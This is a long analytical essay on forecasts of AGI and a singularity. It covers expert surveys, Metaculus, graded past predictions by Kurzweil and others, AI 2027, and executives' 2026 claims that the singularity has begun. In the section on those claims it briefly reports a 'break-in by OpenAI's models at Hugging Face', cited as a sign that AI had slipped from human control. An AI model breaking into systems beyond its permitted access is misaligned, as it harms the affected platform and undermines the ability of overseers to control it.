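| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date researchers forecast for all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If researchers could foresee that their date would keep moving earlier, they should move it now, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the latest date may still be too late. The evidence for this is weak because there have been so few revisions.

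The 2042 date comes from researchers who answered before most of the growth in METR's time horizons, and so before most of the evidence in the previous section existed.

These dates come from averaging researchers' forecasts, but people often misread them as the view of a typical researcher. AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points, such as the years by which the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, fits a smooth curve to them, and then averages everyone's curves. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50%, so the published date would be 2047, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the curve-fitting and the averaging depend on the analyst's judgement.

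### How much the definition matters

In a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers forecast when machines would be able to do 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their combined forecast put the 50% date at 2060, almost the same as in the 2016 survey, even though the 2016 milestone was much harder. Either the last 10% of tasks adds little time, or researchers pay more attention to the general idea of human-level AI than to the exact definition.

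A looser definition may have had more effect when the website Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained to do. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of respondents said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031.

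Only 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed, and 20.6% expected it in six to ten years. But 26.2% said that AI could already improve itself recursively, slightly more than the share who said that AGI existed. Some researchers apparently think that recursive self-improvement doesn't require AGI, so it is again risky to assume that AGI comes first and acceleration second. The sample is small and mixes people who published peer-reviewed papers with people who posted preprints, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The survey is also nearly two years newer than the AI Impacts data, and it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the definition, the sample or the progress in between.

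### Converting a conditional date

The FRI panel's date for AGI is conditional on AGI arriving this century. The definition is demanding: a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It also must not cost more than five times as much as a person. (A footnote to the same post gives a different version, in which the system has to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

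The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The panelists then estimated the year in which this would happen if it happened at all, and the median expert answered 2050. FRI's heading for this result gives 2050 without the condition. To remove the condition, multiply:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

So the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation works for the earlier and later dates that they gave.

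| By the end of | If AGI is recognised before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50/80). That is halfway between the conditional values for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, and their conditional median of 2047 implies an unconditional chance of 40% by that year.

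Multiplying the two medians gives an approximate result, because FRI calculated each one separately. An expert in the middle of the group on one question may be near one extreme on the other.

The question also depends on when panelists agree, which may be years after the technology arrives. More than a fifth of the Cybernews respondents, a clear minority, already believed that AGI existed. If the FRI panel is similarly divided over some future system, a forecast that correctly predicts when most members will agree could still give a date several years after the technology arrived.

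AI Impacts' dates for HLMI are conditional too. The organization asked researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption but did not ask how likely that was, so nobody can convert their answers exactly into unconditional forecasts. If there is a 10% chance of a disruption that prevents HLMI, the 50% chance by 2047 falls to 45%.

### Tasks and occupations

Some respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered a question about HLMI, and others answered one about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Those asked about HLMI, which concerns tasks rather than occupations, gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Those asked about full automation gave it a 50% chance by 2116.

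The two answers seem to contradict each other. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. If anything, all occupations should become automatable slightly before all tasks do, because some tasks aren't part of anybody's job.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are so far apart, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. For this to explain the gap, researchers would have to think a major disruption quite likely.
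- Respondents in the occupations group first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought difficulties to mind.
- People may associate occupations more strongly than tasks with physical work.
- Some people may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only when it would be feasible.

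If the second explanation is right, it still isn't clear which date to prefer. The examples may have corrected careless optimism about "every task", or may have drawn people's attention to unusually hard cases.

Answers about AI research itself were inconsistent in the same way. In 2016, researchers who had studied in North America gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 74 years, but their median estimate for automating the job of AI researcher was about 124 years. AI research consists of tasks, so its automation can't come 50 years after machines outperform people at all of them. The inconsistency matters for forecasting a singularity date because the feedback models start from automated AI research.

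Another experiment in the surveys changed only the form of the question. Half the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away in answers to the first version and 34 years away in answers to the second. AI Impacts gives both versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

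The headline date could have been 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 with no change in the researchers' views. The movement over time is more trustworthy than the date because AI Impacts asked the questions in the same way each time. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier.

### Who answers, and what they know

In 2023 AI Impacts reached 18,459 researchers, and 15% of them replied, many for a $50 reward. If people who expect HLMI soon were more likely to respond, the survey's forecast date would be too early. The invitation therefore described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

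Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions adopted the perspective of people who fear human extinction. AI Impacts replies that the median estimate of extinction risk is the same among researchers who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines. This is a good answer to a complaint about the risk estimates, but it doesn't show whether the dates are biased.

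People who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The regional gap was much larger in 2016, when Asian respondents expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a researcher's date.

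Researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. These researchers have the advantage of seeing unreleased systems, but people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take such jobs, and their employers benefit when investors share that expectation. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the great majority of the FRI panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders describe when they warn of imminent superintelligence.

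Building AI is also a different skill from forecasting it. An AI researcher knows which methods are working and which problems remain unsolved, but the date of HLMI depends on investment, chip supply and regulation too, and a specialist in computer vision may know no more about those than anyone else. Grace and colleagues cite a long study of political predictions in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, but they are more hopeful about forecasting technology, because progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been fairly regular over long periods, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable.

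An average of many guesses is usually better than a single guess because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Shared errors do not, and AI researchers may share some because they read many of the same papers and were all surprised by ChatGPT. They also disagree a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an example from the FRI panel, whose members estimated the chance that AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

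Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they have the opposite qualifications: a good record on other subjects, but usually no special knowledge of AI. Their conditional date for AGI is only three years earlier than the experts'. The agreement makes it less likely that 2050 simply reflects AI researchers' enthusiasm for their own field. It is less reassuring about errors that both groups could make, since a superforecaster's record comes from questions that resolved within months or a few years, whereas the AGI question runs until 2100. (How the panel's shorter-term forecasts have turned out is a matter for the next section.)

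### Metaculus

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, people can update their predictions at any time. This avoids the delay of a survey published almost two years after people answered it, but the forecasters are self-selected, and many take part because they are interested in AI.

The site's two best-known questions about when AGI will arrive use different tests. The easier test, for "weakly general" AI, requires a system to pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person) and do well on a few exams and a video game. The harder test, for the "first general AI system", has a longer and more adversarial Turing test and also requires the system to assemble a model car from instructions, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date even if AI matched people at everything else. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for the easier test, from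 about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the harder one, from about 1,900.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts by five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years. The average forecast on Metaculus fell from roughly 50 years to roughly five in the four years to early 2025. By July 2026 the forecast for the harder milestone was about six years away, so the steep fall seems to have stopped.

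The median AGI dates from Metaculus forecasters and the FRI panel differ by about 18 years, or about 25 without the condition attached to FRI's date. FRI's test is broader in most respects, since it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and it requires a majority of the panel to agree. But it doesn't require robotics, which should make it easier to meet. The different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. 80,000 Hours judged none of the groups especially reliable, and concluded that their forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

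### What the public expects

The FRI panel also includes a sample of the American public, who answer some of the same questions. Most of them took an active part in earlier research, and FRI weights their answers to match the national population.

In the spring of 2026, members of the public expected slower progress than experts did. Asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The public also gave lower ratings for AI's impact in 2040 and had hardly raised them since the previous summer. Superforecasters had raised theirs by almost twice as much as experts had. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the panel's forecasts.

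People can expect AI to advance slowly and still worry about its effects. In the same survey, only 42% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

Other polls cover only whether people think an event is likely, not when they expect it. In October 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% said AI was at least somewhat likely to grow too advanced for humans to control, and 53% said it was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Loss of control is part of most definitions of a singularity, but respondents could consider it likely without believing in accelerating progress. The question also did not mention a year, so people who expect loss of control in 2030 could give the same answer as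 people who expect it in 2300.

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, does ask for dates in its survey on AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). In 2023 the median American adult expected sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences, within five years, far sooner than any expert date for HLMI from the same period. The two aren't comparable, though, because a machine might be sentient without being able to do people's jobs, or the reverse.

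Walsh's survey is a better comparison, because he asked experts and non-experts the same question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The experts typically gave dates decades later than the non-experts did. On the FRI panel in 2026, by contrast, the public is more cautious than the experts. Walsh and FRI recruited different kinds of people and asked about different milestones, so the two surveys can't show that the public has become more sceptical. A simpler possibility is that experts now expect HLMI sooner, since the date in AI Impacts' surveys moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. The public may have less reason to revise their dates after a new research result, especially if their expectations come from films, news stories and the chatbots they use at work.

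## How past predictions turned out

Since the 1950s, people have predicted when human-level or superhuman AI would arrive, and several of those dates have passed, so we can check them. The population doomsday predicted for 13 November 2026 has also passed, and researchers marked it with a conference in Vienna, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). Most of the predictions below concern machines that might lead to a singularity, not the singularity itself.

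| Author | Year made | Event | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine (more likely than not) | By 2000 | Did not happen |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines that can do any work a man can do | By 1985 | Did not happen |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Human-level intelligence in supercomputers | By 2010 | Fast enough hardware, by his estimate, but no such intelligence |
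| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Window still open |
| Hans Moravec | 1998 | Human-level AI | By 2040 | Pending |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI, able to pass a Turing test | By 2029 | Pending |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Pending |

### The dates that have passed

Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, was the most clearly wrong. In 1965 he predicted that machines would be able to do any work people can do within twenty years, but in 1985 they could do very little of it. He and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no machine beat the champion in a match until 1997.

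Good's prediction is harder to score because he gave only rough odds. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for someone who said 50%. This is only one prediction, so the bad score could be due to luck.

Moravec was right about the hardware, since supercomputers passed his 1988 estimate of the brain's speed in the early 2000s, well before his deadline. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) helps explain why the intelligence he predicted didn't follow. Some progress comes from "grind", meaning a lot of ordinary work and money, and forecasters predict it fairly well. Even video game release dates are usually not wildly wrong. Progress that needs a new insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Faster chips came from grind, but Moravec's date for intelligence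 also assumed that no important insight was missing.

Vinge's window has about four years left. *How's that Singularity coming along?* also quotes an earlier date from his article, which predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years." That period ended in 2023, but we can't yet say whether he was right. If someone builds such a mind in 2028, people could still argue about whether the means existed five years earlier.

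Vinge said that hardware levelling off in the early 2000s would be a sign of a world without a singularity. That did not clearly happen. Processor clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and total performance kept rising.

A prediction should lose some credibility as its window passes without the event. Suppose Vinge had given a 90% chance to his 26-year window, spread evenly over the years, and 10% to later dates or never. If the singularity hasn't happened by the end of 2026, 22 of those years will have passed, which eliminates 76 of the 90 percentage points. That leaves 14 points for the rest of the window and 10 for later or never, so the chance of a singularity by 2030 is 14/24, or about 58%. This calculation leaves out what people have learned about AI since 1993, which could easily matter more than the passing of time.

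### Always twenty years away

Well-known predictions are a poor sample, partly because people enjoy repeating the embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had found by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint for a range and the median for a group of experts. If a prediction gave a date only for superintelligence or a partial form of AI, he used that date. Some choices made a large difference. For example, "within thirty years" means 15 years ahead if read as a range, but 30 if read as an end date.

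The 95 predictions varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But 34 of them (36%) placed the arrival of AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 followed a similar pattern.

A cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check the prediction during their career. Still, an honest forecaster could say "twenty years" for decades. Suppose AI depends on a discovery that has the same chance h of happening in any year. The chance that people are still waiting after t years is about

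e^(−ht)

and the median wait is ln 2/h, or 0.69/h, however long they have already waited. A median of twenty years means that h is about 3.5% a year. A forecaster who believed this in 1962 would have given a one-in-eight chance that there would still be no AI in 2022. Sixty years without success should make her lower h, but they don't show that her original estimate was foolish.

Forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys have since moved into the same range. Researchers' combined forecast for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in December 2024.

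Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts did no better than non-experts such as journalists and writers, came from a comparison with a spreadsheet error. They had reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones were for AI arriving 16 to 25 years later. AI Impacts reported the error in 2016, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so the comparison doesn't show whether expertise helps. The clustering in the whole set doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. The error also doesn't affect their theoretical reason for doubting the experts, which is that people become good at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI in 2040 gets no such feedback.

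The study also tested the Maes-Garreau law, Kevin Kelly's name for the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after expected death, about 17% would fall in that window, so the law gets very little support. A weaker version, that people expect AI to arrive at some point in their lifetimes, could still be true.

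### Marking Kurzweil

Kurzweil made far more checkable predictions than most forecasters, including long lists for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He assessed his predictions for 2009 twice, counting 102 of 108 (94%) as correct in one assessment and 127 of 147 (86%) in another.

Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and they were much less generous. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50%. The harshest group of assessors rated 30% of the predictions true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Assessors typically found slightly more than a tenth impossible to judge.

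The results for 2019 were considerably worse, as *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the breakdown:

| Verdict | Share of the 2019 predictions |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Much of the difference between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes from what each counted as correct. His 127 successes included 12 that he called only "essentially correct". Many predictions also describe how common a technology will be, not just whether it will exist. For 2019, he wrote that phone calls would "routinely" include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn over the eyes. Hardly anyone made phone calls that way, though a lenient grader could point to virtual-reality headsets.

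Armstrong's instructions to the volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* required a prediction to be true in 2019 itself. Exact wording also mattered, so a prediction about "2018" could be false when the same prediction about "around 2018" was true. The volunteers had only the text to go on, whereas Kurzweil knew what he had meant by each sentence and had an interest in the result. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found his predictions difficult to score.

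Both sides' percentages are hard to interpret. The volunteers had to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a full success. But a detailed prediction about technology ten years ahead can fail in many ways, so Armstrong thought that even 30%, the harshest group's score for the 2009 predictions, was much better than chance. Based on this record, he considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

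About half of Kurzweil's predictions were right after ten years and about a quarter after twenty. This is a fairly weak reason to doubt his more distant dates, because the misses were not independent. Three-dimensional phone calls and the "all-enveloping tactile environment", another of his false predictions for 2019, both needed people to adopt virtual reality. A single mistake about virtual reality could therefore make several predictions false, and it would be little evidence about AI.

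Whether Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 comes true may also depend, as on Metaculus, on which version of the test is used. A computer could pass a test based on a short conversation but fail a long, adversarial one in the same year.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake, underestimating AI progress. Benjamin Todd, who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and his own with later results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

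| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
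| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians are still checking it, which could take years. But Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. He had forecast a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027.

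He gives two reasons for his errors. Early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated exponential growth. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 10% after three more years, while doubling every year gives 32%.

Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents expected AI to score 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best system scored 81%. Most forecasters on the institute's panel correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Those effects matter more to Nordhaus's definition of a singularity than any test score.

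### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made enough numerical predictions for its creators to grade themselves. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. It reached $500 billion by October, taking about six months instead of two, so progress on this measure was roughly a third as fast as predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

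Their overall figure in February 2026 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions in the same data gives 75%. A preliminary update in July raised the overall figure to about 75%. Todd gives a range of 70% to 90%, based on the project's later update.

In the scenario, AI automates all coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year, 33 months after publication. Dividing each period by the pace gives a new date.

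| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | spring 2028 |

The calculation assumes that the pace stays the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, and in February their adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In late 2025, the critic Gary Marcus noted in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo himself now expected a later date, and concluded that AGI had never been coming in 2027. A year later, the AI 2027 project's forecasters moved their estimate earlier again. They said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

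They changed their minds mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to imply that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been under 4% in their most aggressive model. So either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, which is a real possibility given how uncertain the estimate is.

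Forecast dates that move by two years and back within about 18 months need wide margins of error, though revising a forecast in both directions is not a fault in itself. Marcus's claim about 2027 is still unresolved.

### The case that the singularity keeps being postponed

In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin says he thinks the old pattern has continued, and compares superhuman AI with fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away. He supports this mostly by reprinting his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which he says anticipated nearly all the claims in today's debate.

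Quiggin's review argued that computing was an exception in a slow-moving world. He had waited six weeks for the book to arrive from America, about as long as delivery by steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time. Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and recent biotechnology had produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the Pill. Anyone who extrapolates from computers to all of human life has to explain why these other trends will change.

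That objection is still good, but "postponed" describes Simon's forecast better than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil has kept the same dates since 2005, and neither has passed. The review also reported that chip-makers' plans would allow perhaps another hundredfold increase in computing power. Typical chips then had hundreds of millions of transistors, and the largest AI chips now have more than 100 billion, so engineers have gone well beyond those plans.

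Quiggin's economic argument is stronger. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he asks how much more computation people buy when it gets cheaper. If the quantity they buy is proportional to P^(−ε), where P is the price and ε is the elasticity of demand, total spending is proportional to

P × P^(−ε) = P^(1−ε)

Suppose the price of information technology falls a thousandfold. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, spending doesn't change. If it is 1.2, spending quadruples, and if it is 0.8, spending falls to a quarter. Quiggin says the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, which is why information technology has kept a broadly constant share of the economy despite enormous falls in price. For AI to take over the economy, the elasticity would have to stay above 1.

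The rapid growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue suggests that spending on AI is rising even as computation gets cheaper. However, customers are also paying for better models, and some of the money may come from their budgets for other software. Quiggin thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unaffected, though he says nobody can tell for sure.

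*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research is similar enough to mathematics for AI to improve at it just as suddenly. If Patel is right, Quiggin's few transformed fields would include AI research, which speeds up AI itself, and fields outside that group might not remain unaffected for long.

### What a track record can show

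Every predicted date for human-level AI that has passed was wrong, but the same is true of any event that hasn't happened yet. In 1902 it was true of powered flight, which the Wright brothers achieved the following year. We therefore can't tell from the failed dates whether forecasters misunderstood the problem or were merely early. We could learn more from their probabilities, but few early forecasters gave any.

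The failures are also fewer than they appear, because the forecasters read one another's work and often used the same estimates of the brain. If every pair of n forecasts has errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI predictions, but if it were 0.5, Armstrong and Sotala's 15 failures would count as about two.

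Recent forecasts that predicted too little progress have the same problem. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizons all rose faster than expected largely because one trend continued, so they are closer to one surprise than to three. They are also unrepresentative of AI's work, because forecasting panels prefer questions with clear answers and AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI lags well behind on messier work.

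Adjusting for the record up to 2000 would move today's dates later, while adjusting for 2025 and 2026 would move them earlier. Armstrong and Sotala's advice to greatly increase the uncertainty in any AI date seems better than either correction. The recent results give some reason to trust forecasters who expected fast progress when they predict benchmarks over the next year or two. They provide much less evidence about what happens after AI can do all of the research, because no forecast about that period can be checked yet.

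## Claims that the singularity has already begun

In 2026, several technology executives said that the singularity had already started, so nobody needed to forecast it any longer. Most of the statements in the table come from *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) or *AI singularity explained* (Shivam).

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI shows a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" |
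| January 2026 | Elon Musk | "we have entered the singularity" |
| 20 May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" |
| 22 July 2026 | Elon Musk | "We are in the Singularity" |
| 25 July 2026 | Sam Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
| August 2026 | Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe | "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity" |
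| 17 October 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | "The singularity is here" |

These people made different claims. Hassabis called current AI agents a dress rehearsal, which places the event itself in the future. In his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that AI's help with its own development "isn't the same thing as an AI system completely autonomously updating its own code", and he expected a gradual change that people would get used to. But a year later he said "This is the moment" on the *Relentless* podcast, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

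Musk's July post was a reply to someone writing about recent AI news, including a break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Collisons made their claim in a letter to investors, where they admitted the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" but said Stripe had been operating on that basis since January. A company can sensibly plan for something it considers only fairly likely, so the letter is better evidence of Stripe's strategy than of a singularity.

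### Clark's argument

Clark made the most complete case in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) describes the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He starts from the finding that ideas have been getting harder to find. AI can now do some of the skilled work that research needs. It did so first in software, where Clark thinks it is better than the vast majority of engineers, and early signs of this ability appeared in science in 2026. AI systems proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems and often supplied the main insight. Biologists used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates. AI can also operate laboratory equipment remotely, so it can help run experiments as well as suggest them.

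The strongest part of the argument is that the same general-purpose model can do most of these jobs. A better model could therefore help nearly all sciences at once, whereas a better microscope helps only a few. Companies can also copy a model. Clark told his audience that he had needed almost 40 years to gain the experience for the speech, and that there was only one of him. With AI, a scientist could supervise hundreds or thousands of experts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* describes Clark's feedback loop, in which discoveries lead to better technology and infrastructure, which people use to build more capable AI.

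This is a good reason to expect faster research, but a weaker one to say that the singularity has begun, because Clark himself expects the pace of science as a whole to rise "in the coming years". Most of his evidence from 2026 consists of proposed proofs and drug candidates that scientists still have to check or test. In October, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers that addressed more than 370 open problems, and Kahn notes that mathematicians may need years to work through them.

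Clark also uses a looser definition than Vinge, whom he quotes. Vinge's sentence begins "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", and Clark keeps the rapid progress but drops that condition. His definition is closer to the accelerating change that Ulam recalled discussing with von Neumann. Clark seems to treat AI that designs its own successors as a separate, later event. He names 2028 for it if pressed, according to Wisdom of Crowds, which recorded a conversation with him.

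### The replies, and who profits

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. The complaint fits Altman and Musk, whom he was answering, well, but it doesn't apply to Clark, who gave a definition. Marcus thought Hassabis's "foothills" claim was safer.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that even Altman believed the singularity had begun. Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which seems inconsistent with the singularity already being here. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, also objected, saying, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Of the experts whose comments to Business Insider are reported by Shivam, only the author James Barrat agreed with Altman, because he thought the Hugging Face break-in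 showed that AI had "slipped from our control".

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* In March he had said that AGI had effectively been achieved. The two positions are compatible, since AGI could exist without setting off a singularity.

Nearly everyone on the list has money at stake. Clark spoke about a month before Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November. Investors pushed the shares 17% above the offer price that day, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares*. Altman and Musk run companies that sell AI, and Stripe earns fees from the new businesses that AI helps people start. Huang has mixed interests, because excitement about AI helps sell chips, but fear of it could lead governments to slow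 the industry, which he opposes.

An executive with shares to sell might declare a singularity whether or not one had begun, so declarations alone are weak evidence. Mathematicians can check a proof and outsiders can repeat a test, whatever the speaker's motives. It is therefore better to examine the evidence for each definition separately.

### Machines that design their successors

Under the strictest definition, the singularity starts when AI designs its own successor and no person directs the work. To show that this has happened, a company would need a model for which AI chose the research questions, designed the experiments and managed the training, and then a second model that the first built in the same way.

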